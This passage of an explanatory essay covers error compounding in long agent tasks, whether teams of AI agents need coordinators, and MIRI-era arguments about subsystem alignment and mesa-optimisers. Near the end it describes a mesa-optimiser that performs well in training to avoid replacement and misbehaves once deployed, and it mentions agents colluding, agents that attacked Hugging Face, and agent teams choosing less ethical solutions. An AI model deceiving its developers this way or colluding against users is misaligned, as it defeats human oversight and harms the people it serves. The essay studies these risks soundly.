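Zhao's remedy is to compare repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose a task of length t has an unknown difficulty Z, and an agent completes it with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where s is a constant. The k here describes each task separately, unlike Hamilton's k, which describes the average over many tasks. Two attempts both succeed with the square of this probability, which is the same as the chance of completing one task of equal difficulty that is

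2^(1/k)

times as long. With a constant hazard, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If they are as likely as one success on a task of only 1.4 hours, then k is 2 and the hazard rises within the task. If the matching task is longer than two hours, the hazard falls.

Zhao applied this to two sets of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the earlier set, attempts from separate batches suggested a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models. In the later set, the main analysis suggested a rising hazard for nine of ten models, but for none once Zhao kept only the tasks whose human completion times METR had measured rather than estimated.

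The method assumes that attempts at a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, and that longer tasks are not harder per minute. A rising hazard might mean that mistakes compound, or that a task twice as long for a person is more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao thinks telling these explanations apart requires experiments with the same task at several lengths.

Nobody yet knows how much of the growth in time horizons comes from fewer mistakes and how much from better recovery from them, so I would not use the horizon data as evidence for either.

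### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

A more direct test is to plant mistakes in an agent's work and measure what it does next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with a simple task that required almost no planning or knowledge.

Each model had a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stood for 14 and "chair" for −9, the right answers after those two words would be 14 and 5. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake.

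The models became less accurate as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues checked only whether the model had added each new number correctly to its own previous answer, so the decline came from new mistakes rather than from earlier wrong totals carried forward.

Accuracy might have fallen because the text grew longer, or because the models' earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length mattered. The models also did worse the more errors the history contained, an effect the researchers called self-conditioning.

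Making the models larger fixed only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still did worse when that history contained mistakes. This is probably because language models learn to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

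This violates LeCun's assumption that errors are independent, and it makes the outlook worse than he concluded. But it did not happen in versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful results) to reason in writing before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the answers did no harm.

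Reasoning also let models do more in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could add up only a handful of numbers at once, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could add up more than 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. All of these models are more than a year old, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The comparison with and without reasoning is more useful because it shows that changing how a model works can remove a kind of error that making models larger did not.

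Sinha and colleagues also asked the models to verify the previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary, but this worked less well. Gemma3 models did better at first, but their performance collapsed once the checks had used up the space available for text. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped more because it removed old mistakes, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs to continue.

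It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters outside this task. Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts on three more realistic agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures looked similar, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until they were stuck. They did not control the agents' histories in those tests, so an agent may have repeated a mistake simply because it never knew how to do that part of the task.

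### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided both problems by giving every step to a fresh agent. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models of the time, working alone, usually succeeded with five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

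Each MAKER agent made one move. It received a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. It did not see a long history that might contain earlier mistakes. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model.

MAKER then voted on every move. It kept asking new agents until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong agents give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

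1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If agents err once in a thousand moves, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion, and a run of a million moves succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, such a run would practically never succeed. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. The actual run used a lead of three and made no mistakes.

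The voting depends on the steps being small. Two agents usually agree on a single move, but if each wrote out a thousand moves, their answers would rarely match exactly and the vote would take impossibly long to settle. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical study, similarly attributes MAKER's reliability to combining small steps with checks at every step.

Voting alone was still not quite enough, because some errors were shared between agents. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format were more often wrong. MAKER discarded such answers outright and asked again, which removed some of the shared errors.

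In the running-sum experiment, by contrast, taking a majority vote at every turn barely helped. One likely reason is that every vote came from a model with the same long history, including the same mistakes, whereas MAKER's agents started afresh.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The strategy determines exactly one correct move from any position, so the votes are easy to compare. An agent doesn't need to know how the disks reached their position. Because Meyerson and colleagues knew the right answer to every step, they could also measure the error rate on a sample of moves and choose the model and the number of votes before starting.

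An ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle without any mistakes, as the paper acknowledges. The experiment tested whether language models could carry out a very long procedure, and MAKER's success is strong evidence that they can. It refutes the idea that small errors in each step must ruin a long task. MAKER has built-in voting that corrects errors in the way von Neumann described, without a meta-level controller.

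The MAKER experiment did not test whether agents can find the procedure themselves. A person writing a large program has to decide what the steps are, and may discover halfway through that the plan was wrong. There are often several good ways to take a step, and two agents that choose different ones would split the vote even if both were right. Meyerson and colleagues suggest letting agents also vote on how to divide up a task, and they report promising early results with multiplying large numbers, though multiplication also has a known procedure and one right answer.

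"Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors" also argues that tiny steps could make AI safer, because an agent that sees only one step has less opportunity to do harm or collude with other agents. But such an agent also can't notice that the whole plan is wrong. The paper's system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle using a strategy in its prompt that works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, agents following that strategy would make about two million legal moves, win every vote, and leave the tower on the wrong peg.

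## Do teams of AI agents need a coordinator?

Teams of AI agents often don't need a coordinator. They need to divide the work and catch mistakes, but a shared task list and tests can do much of this without an agent in charge. MAKER needed no coordinator because its strategy fixed every step in advance. Most projects have no such strategy, and whether a coordinator helps them depends on the task.

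*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on the same tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, each agent worked alone and the system joined the answers together without comparing them. In a decentralised team, the agents debated for several rounds and tried to agree. A centralised team had a coordinator that divided the task among the agents and checked their results. A hybrid team also had a coordinator, but its agents could talk to one another directly. All five designs had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so each agent in a team could do less than the single agent.

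The average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks, leaving out the hybrid teams, were:

| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

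Teams gained most in financial analysis, where the work is easy to divide. One agent can follow regulatory news while another reads a company's filings and a third looks at its operations. The coordinator then combines their findings.

Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps that depend on one another. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages about work that one agent could do alone.

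In the sixth set, agents typed commands to a computer. A coordinator lowered success from 34% to 28%, while independent agents scored 35%. Each design was tested with each model on only 20 of these tasks and 20 of the software tasks, so small differences in those two sets are weak evidence.

### How far errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are not ratios of failed tasks, since a single agent already failed about 53% of tasks and no team could fail 17 times as many.

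The difference in task failure rates was much smaller. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as many as a single agent. Centralised teams failed on 54% and decentralised teams on 52%. The error factor on its own didn't significantly predict a team's success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination.

So it mattered a good deal that agents' work could be challenged before it went into the result, but agents debating as equals challenged it about as well as a coordinator did. Coordinators were better at preventing agents from overlooking something the team had already established. The rate of this error was 8% in centralised teams, 11% in decentralised teams and 24% in independent ones. But coordination can also cause mistakes, such as agents misreading messages or clashing over who does what. The rate of these mistakes was only 1.8% in centralised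 teams but reached 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for communication.

The study's most robust finding is that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent can do about 45% of the tasks by itself. A stronger agent leaves fewer failures for a team to prevent, but the team still has to pay for its messages. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the total number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) that n agents took:

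turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Ten agents would take about 157 turns by this formula, compared with 7 for a single agent. That is a lot to fit into a fixed budget, which here averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt.

### How coordinated teams fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues studied failures directly in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). In the first version of the study, as described in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), expert annotators examined five open-source systems on 150 tasks and identified fourteen types of failure. The annotators' labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A later version of the dataset has more than 1,600 labelled records from seven systems, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

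*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the rates from a version with just over 200 records. About 42% of the failures came from how people had specified the system or task. These included agents disobeying instructions or repeating finished steps. Another 37% arose between agents, for example when one ignored what another had told it or didn't ask about an unclear request. The remaining 21% were failures to check the result properly.

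These percentages are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how often teams fail. Some of the failures could also happen to an agent working alone. But a coordinator clearly didn't prevent them, because the agents in the systems that Cemri's team studied shared a coordinator and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. Agents that work for different people and keep their own records have no shared conversation history to lose, but one agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may delegate a job and then not use the result.

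Cemri and colleagues tried defining the agents' roles more clearly and organising the teams better, but these changes alone were not enough. They didn't expect better models to be enough either, because even "organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed." They tested refinements of existing systems, so a more thorough redesign might have achieved more.

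### A compiler team and a stalled team

Carlini's compiler project and Cursor's first coding teams seem to give conflicting evidence on whether agents need a coordinator. Both used agents of equal status that chose their own work, but Carlini's agents wrote a compiler that could build Linux, while Cursor's got stuck.

In Carlini's team, the tests did much of a coordinator's job. Each failing test was a small job that an agent could usually do without consulting the others, and the agent knew it had finished when the test passed. The task files and version control stopped two agents from doing the same job. Carlini designed all of this, and the phrase "without active human intervention" in Carlini's account refers to the agents' nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents could not divide up the Linux kernel themselves, so Carlini did it for them.

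At Cursor, a lock on the shared task file was meant to let only one agent change it at a time. Some agents failed while holding the lock, some tried to take a lock they already held, and others changed the file without taking the lock. The developers then let every agent read the file freely but rejected an edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but still no agent took responsibility for the hard problems.

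Fixing the file could not have solved that, because a claiming system prevents collisions but doesn't affect which jobs agents tend to choose. Cursor then introduced planners, which decided what jobs needed doing. Lin reports that with planners and workers, hundreds of agents worked on a single project at once and wrote more than a million lines of code. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases* summarises a later design in which one planner at the top hands parts of a project to further planners, and thousands of agents build a web browser.

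Cursor is a vendor describing its own system, not reporting a controlled experiment. The two projects also differed in task and team size, so the coordinator may not explain the different results. One plausible explanation is that Carlini's agents couldn't avoid difficult work for long, because a hard test kept failing until one of them dealt with it, however many small improvements the others made.

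Tests can't do everything a good manager would, though. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the Claude compiler's code and was generally impressed. But he argued, in Willison (2026), *The Claude C Compiler*, that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over writing the code. The sixteen agents had hundreds of tests for whether the compiler worked, but no comparable test for whether its design would make the next feature easy to add. This may be partly why new features kept breaking old ones.

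### A thousand agents and a proof checker

Mathematics provides a stricter check than software tests. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Someone must first formalise the proof, which means writing it as code in far more detail than mathematicians normally give.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, following the argument Andrew Wiles published in 1995. The final proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems.

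Without checking, even rare mistakes would have ruined a project with so many theorems. Suppose agents get each proof right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that all 29,500 proofs are right is then less than one in a trillion. If Lean checks each proof as it comes in, about 30 fail and the agents rewrite them. An error then takes extra time to fix but doesn't spoil the theorems that depend on it.

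Several early attempts failed even though the agents were writing their proofs in Lean. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could split a difficult statement into smaller ones, and any agent could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. The platform also made checking faster and helped agents find theorems they could reuse, so the shared tree may not be the only reason the effort succeeded. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, also occasionally told the agents what to prioritise.

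Prove2Me is a record of what the team has done and still has to do. The agents chose their tasks from it, but it assigns no work, so it is not a coordinator in the sense used here. The early teams failed even though they had a nearly perfect check, and a later team with the same check and a good record succeeded.

Two months later Anthropic tried again without Prove2Me or a researcher's directions. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, with one lead and 999 helpers. The agents had Lean, a shared store for their code, and an empty database to organise as they liked. Their instructions were for the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and for the helpers to expect work from the lead. The team finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as in September, and its proof was one-seventh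 as long.

The Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) ("Anthropic made 1,000 AI agents reconstruct the proof of Fermat's theorem by themselves in 28.7 hours") describes how the lead agent ran the project. In the first ten minutes, it set up database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It divided the helpers into groups of 16 or 17 and distributed the 60 statements to be proved among them.

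After about 27 minutes the team had proved three statements. The helpers thought 47 of the others were too hard for the time available, so the lead set those aside and moved nearly everybody to the remaining ten. The team proved all ten in about 70 minutes and then returned to the harder ones. By then the helpers had begun to create subtasks and take them without waiting for orders.

The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of being finished. The lead eventually put about 750 helpers on it. They broke it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it 18 minutes before Lean confirmed the whole proof.

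Besides handing out work, the lead used the helpers' reports to judge how the project was going and changed the plan, which is meta-level control. But the helpers did most of the detailed planning at the end, and only a comparison with a leaderless team could show how much difference the lead made.

The second team also had a large head start. Martin and colleagues gave it 47 lemmas (smaller proved results) from the September project, the necessary definitions, and a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. The team therefore started with some of the hardest division of labour already done. The harness, the software that ran the agents, also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left and encouragement to keep going.

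Another large project similarly combined direction with freedom. The company Axiom Math had AI agents formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related subjects, and they produced roughly 16 million lines of checked code. In Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom says the company imposed a hierarchy but did not dictate what every agent did. The agents found their own tasks and worked out which ones they could do in parallel. One of the company's Lean experts also taught them what good formal mathematics looks like, something a proof checker can't judge.

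### Can a reliable check replace a coordinator?

A coordinator assigns work and checks it. These projects suggest that a reliable external check can replace the coordinator's checking, but that it can replace the assigning only if it also breaks the work into pieces. Carlini's hundreds of small tests did this, and his team needed no coordinator while there were still tests to pass. The kernel was an equally reliable test, but it didn't divide the work. Lean could reject a bad proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it didn't show the agents which smaller theorems to prove first.

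A shared record such as Prove2Me can fill much of that gap. It works well in mathematics because the agents can state exactly what each piece must prove before anyone proves it. If the pieces are correct and fit together, the whole is correct. But in software, two modules can each pass their tests and still conflict, as the lander's leg sensors and landing software did.

Tests and lists cannot settle every decision. The lead in the November project set aside 47 statements, though none had become false or impossible. Lean could not determine whether the time was better spent elsewhere, so the lead decided by comparing reports from across the team. In Carlini's project, Carlini was the one who noticed that sixteen agents were doing the work of one.

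Checking a proof also does not show that the problem was stated correctly. *Left to Solve*, a website launched in November 2026, lets people put their AI agents to work on open mathematical problems and uses Lean to check the results. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that if somebody translates a problem into Lean wrongly, an agent can prove something else. The site lists valid proofs of wrongly stated questions. This is competent misdirection on a small scale, and more agents or a stricter proof checker would not prevent it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement the agents had proved matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics.

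### When nothing can check the answer

Many tasks have no automatic checker like Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs. A team of agents forecasting an event, for example, can only check its members' reasoning until the event happens. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how three ways of organising such teams went wrong on particular questions. In the first, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a minority view that was correct. In the second, each agent passed its work to the next, and later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, the agents were supposed to reach a consensus and drifted towards the midpoint of their opinions.

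These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen. But each team's forecast looked normal, and a user couldn't have told from it that the discussion had made it worse. A coordinator might have protected the minority view if it had recognised that it was right. It could easily have agreed with the majority instead, especially since agents that run on similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

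Ethical limits are also hard to turn into a test. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* that the study by Shen and colleagues, which included the news recommender, covered twelve tasks. In some of them, agents with different specialities gave business advice as a simulated consultancy. According to Anthropic's summary, the teams found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. Adding a coordinator can make this problem worse if, like the software team's project manager, it leaves constraints out of the instructions it passes on.

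Sometimes there is no single right answer to check, because different people want different things. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of Claude had contradictory tasks on a shared program. As the title indicates, the agents reached a truce that didn't serve their users. Even if they had coordinated perfectly, they would have had no way of knowing whose task should give way.

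### Will newer models need coordinators?

The strongest models in Kim and colleagues' experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. If their 45% threshold still holds, newer models will gain less from teamwork on the same tasks because they can do more of them alone. Teams could still help on harder tasks. Kim and colleagues tested their predictions on newer models only for web research, where the predictions were reasonably accurate.

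By July 2026 Anthropic was recommending coordinators mainly as a way to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that when the expensive model Fable 5 planned web research and the cheaper Sonnet 5 carried it out, the team performed 96% as well as Fable 5 alone, at 46% of the cost. In Kim and colleagues' web-research experiments, centralised teams did better with strong workers under a weak coordinator than with weak workers under a strong one. Anthropic's figures compare its team with a single strong agent, so the two results are compatible, but they lead to different advice about where to put the best model.

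Findings about the best size for a team may not last either. One of Kim and colleagues' models did best in teams of seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had agents build web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens, on average, in teams of about eight. It also concluded that how agents interact matters as well as how many there are. The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had 1,000 agents, but they could look up what they needed in the database instead of discussing everything with one another. They also used about six billion output tokens in the September project, more than a million times what Kim and colleagues allowed for a typical attempt.

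A design that fails with one model can also work with a better one. Carlini reports that early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler could pass large test suites. If he had tried his leaderless team a year earlier, he might have blamed the lack of a leader for failures caused by weak models. The failures that Cemri and colleagues catalogued in 2025, such as agents forgetting their instructions or ignoring other agents, might likewise be fixed by better supervision or just by more capable models.

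The two Fermat projects suggest that models are getting better at organising themselves. In September the agents needed a platform that people had designed for the purpose, while in November they built their own task system in ten minutes. The head start makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model. Agents can also organise themselves for tasks that people haven't chosen, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed.

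## Would a capable AI without a well-understood top level break down, do as intended or pursue another aim?

The agent that led the November Fermat project decided within half an hour to set 47 statements aside. Its developers know how they trained the model behind it, but much less about how it reaches such a decision. In 2017, a small group of researchers argued over what would happen if this were true of all the most capable AI systems.

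The dispute centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, its research on "highly reliable agent designs" aimed at agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned. MIRI expected other developers to take a quicker route. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, guessed that the fastest way to human-level AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms." A kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. Muehlhauser contrasted it with autopilot software, whose makers structure it so that they can guarantee certain limits on what it will do.

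### Taylor's argument

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, explained the concern in 2017 by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning inside an AI. Designers understand how the AI does its top-level reasoning. The top level in turn produces subsystem reasoning, which the designers do not understand by default.

AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, has both. It searches through possible sequences of moves, and it learned by playing against itself while a standard algorithm adjusted its neural networks. Its designers understand the search and the training, but they understand much less about how a network picks out promising moves, which may involve something like predicting where each move leads. Taylor thought the top level was dominant because the search and the training explain most of AlphaGo's strength.

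She also imagined a program that learns to play video games by genetic selection. It tries out many policies (rules for choosing what to do), keeps those with high scores and combines their code to make new ones. The designers fully understand the selection process but not the winning policies. With enough computing power, those policies could come to reason far better than the simple process that selected them.

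A well-understood top level is different from meta-level control. AlphaGo's search performs some of a controller's functions because it can overrule a network's suggestion after looking further ahead, while genetic selection only compares scores. A controller can also be something nobody understands, like the language model that led the Fermat project, and adding one provides supervision without helping the designers understand the system better.

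Taylor put MIRI's argument in five steps, here slightly simplified:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will be good at consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting their results.
2. If AI development goes on as usual, designers will not build this reasoning into the top level.
3. The reasoning will therefore happen in subsystems that the designers do not understand.
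4. It will come with a goal that is in some sense random, and so does not match what people want.
5. The first such systems will therefore have the wrong goals and cause a catastrophe.

The prediction is that such an AI would competently pursue an aim other than the intended one. Taylor was reporting MIRI's view as she understood it, and she had doubts about several steps. She also pointed out that a well-understood top level would not be enough for safety, because designers would still have to direct it at the right objective.

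### Will capable AI make plans that nobody understands?

Owen Cotton-Barratt is an Oxford researcher whose conversation with Taylor prompted her to write down the argument. He most doubted that the first very powerful systems would reason about consequences in general. AlphaGo considers the consequences of moves but does not represent the physical world, and he thought powerful systems might be limited in the same way. This looks less plausible now than it did in 2017, because agents now carry out software projects lasting many hours. Cotton-Barratt also accepted at the time that a system confined to one domain could do great harm if the domain was broad enough.

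Taylor could see the argument about the top level going either way. Researchers might come to understand good reasoning well enough in practice without a complete theory. For example, AlphaGo's search handles uncertainty about calculations it can't finish in time, although nobody has a full theory of that kind of uncertainty.

Events have mostly gone as MIRI feared on this point. The developers of language models wrote the training procedure, but the ability to plan is in the trained network. A partial exception, which Taylor's examples did not anticipate, is that many language models write out their reasoning in words that people can read. This gives designers some view of the subsystem, although the words may leave out part of what the network is doing.

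Good reasoning may also have no simple form. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects the main objections to MIRI's programme, including one from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who expected the details of good reasoning to be messy. If he is right, every capable AI will lack the top level that MIRI wanted, and the practical problem is how to make a messy system safe.

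If powerful AI reasons about consequences and designers do not build that reasoning into the top level, it must happen somewhere else. Nobody disputed this, but Cotton-Barratt doubted that wrong goals must end in catastrophe. Perhaps no single system will ever be powerful enough to cause one, and he was unsure what would happen if many systems had different wrong goals. Taylor replied that such systems might find a way to cooperate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did cooperate, but they had all adopted the same goal, which makes cooperation easier than when goals differ.

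### Would its goal be random?

Most of the disagreement is about the random goal. Taylor expected one because training selects for performance, and very different goals can produce the same performance. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to collect stamps both need computing power, and both have a reason to score well if developers replace low-scoring systems. Developers therefore learn little from a high score about which of the two they have.

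Cotton-Barratt's first intuition was that selection would push the goal towards something reasonable. Taylor thought this possible but unlikely, and her example of Solomonoff induction shook his confidence. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to those that are short and have predicted well so far. Some short programs might simulate whole worlds with intelligent beings in them, and those beings could deliberately predict accurately to gain influence over whoever relied on the predictions. Solomonoff induction would take unlimited computing power, so nobody can run it, but the example suggests that selecting for accuracy alone does not keep out unwanted goals.

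Even if almost all possible goals are bad, it doesn't follow that an AI's goal will almost certainly be bad. Counting possible goals ignores the fact that developers trained the AI on human writing and rewarded it for being useful. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a reply to a later MIRI statement of its case, compares this mistake to guessing how many children a stranger has using only the fact that the answer is a whole number that fits in 32 bits of computer memory. Since 99.98% of such numbers are greater than a million, this reasoning implies that the stranger probably has more than a million children. It throws away what we know about people and keeps only a much weaker fact that follows from it.

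A simple calculation shows what matters instead. Suppose N wrong goals would fit the training results as well as the right one does, and training is w times as likely to produce the right goal as any particular wrong one. The chance that the AI has the right goal is then

w / (w + N)

With 1,000 wrong goals, this is 80% if w is 4,000 but about 1% if w is 10. Counting the wrong goals gives N, but the answer depends just as much on w, which nobody knows how to measure.

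Experience with neural networks gives some reason to think that training favours sensible results. Of the possible networks that fit the training examples, far more would fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks usually do well on new examples of the same kind. This is less reassuring about a goal that would affect behaviour only in situations unlike any in training.

"Random" is therefore too strong. The argument depends only on the weaker premise that training allows goals that differ from the intended one, and there is a well-developed explanation for that.

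### Parts with goals of their own

Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent's parts can "work at cross purposes," and they call the problem of preventing this subsystem alignment. Such conflict can arise because a designer splits a task into subgoals, such as building the stairs in their example of a house. The stairs subsystem should pursue good stairs only as part of a good house. But if it had the whole goal, it would be a second house-building system inside the first, and splitting the task would have achieved nothing. The designer has to give it a simpler goal, and it may then learn to convince the rest of the system that the stairs are good instead of making them good.

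Demski and Garrabrant think designers might manage this for parts they design themselves, but they worry more about parts that come from a search. It is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the system directly, and machine learning works roughly this way. If the problem is rich enough and the search powerful enough, the search may find a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named such a system a mesa-optimiser, and the process that produced it the base optimiser.

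In MIRI's account of mesa-optimisation, a base optimiser is trying to make pizza, and the system it finds, a mesa-optimiser, pursues kneading dough and chopping ingredients for their own sake. Those objectives must have helped make pizza in the cases the base optimiser checked, or it would have chosen a different system. A mesa-optimiser that repeated the original search would save no work, so it tends to have an easier objective that usually goes along with the original one. When circumstances change, pursuing the easier objective may no longer achieve the original one. Designers may therefore fail because they train for the wrong objective, or because the system learns a different objective from the one they train for.

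Evolution is the standard example. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it produced people who want food, sex, status and many other things. These desires are clearly connected to reproduction, but people who understand evolution still use contraception. On this evidence, a mesa-optimiser's goal would be more like a distorted version of the training objective than a random goal. Whether the distortion is harmless depends on how much power the system has and how far its circumstances differ from those of its training.

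A mesa-optimiser that knew about its training could also perform well on purpose so that its developers kept it, then pursue its own objective once they deployed it. Developers might try to catch this by repeatedly pretending that training has ended and watching what the system does. But machine learning ordinarily aims for good average performance, and such a system needs to misbehave only once, when it can do the most damage.

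Several readers thought the general picture exaggerated the danger. In the comments on *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the argument seemed to assume every part pursues a long-term goal without limit. When Shah writes a post, he tries to make it good and hardly thinks about his wider goals, but he does not recheck every word or make each sentence as informative as possible. His subgoal has a time limit or allows only normal ways of writing, and an AI's parts could have similar limits.

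Another reader, a machine learning engineer who writes as nostalgebraist, pointed out that ordinary engineers routinely handle mismatched objectives by restricting what a part can do. One of his models could only choose which of several items to show a user. He argued that not much could go wrong if a superhuman AI replaced it but could still only make that choice. Such a restriction is a form of built-in correction. David Manheim replied that the underlying problem remains however intelligent the part is, because nobody can tell it everything the system is for.

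Shah and nostalgebraist have a good answer for parts that people design, because they can limit those parts' time and outputs. It works less well for a mesa-optimiser, because designers who don't know that a network contains one cannot limit its time. Developers are also now most interested in using, as components, agents with access to the internet and a programmer's tools, whose outputs are much harder to restrict than a choice of items on a screen. Garrabrant seemed to agree that designed parts are the lesser worry. Asked how the part of an agent that forms beliefs could become too strong, he described one that seizes control and destroys everything surprising to make the world easier to predict. He called this "pretty unrealistic" and said a system was much more likely to go off in a random direction.

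### Why a badly designed AI might just not work

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that if an advanced AI's design had a serious flaw, the most likely result was that the system would not work. He also thought it likely that the system would be so obviously misaligned that its developers would see they must not use it. He expected a careful team to fail either because it could not build a capable AI, or because it could tell that its AI was misaligned but could not work out how to fix it in a reasonable time. Soares was correcting Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy. In a 2017 review of MIRI's research, Dewey had attributed to MIRI roughly the view that any small mistake in an advanced AI's design would probably lead to disaster. MIRI's critics often understood it this way.

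Soares worried about mistakes that seem small early on but make the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the text's length at the beginning. Programs written this way can work very well, and C became one of the most successful languages. But if the zero is missing or the text is too long, a program may read or overwrite memory it shouldn't, and attackers still exploit this.

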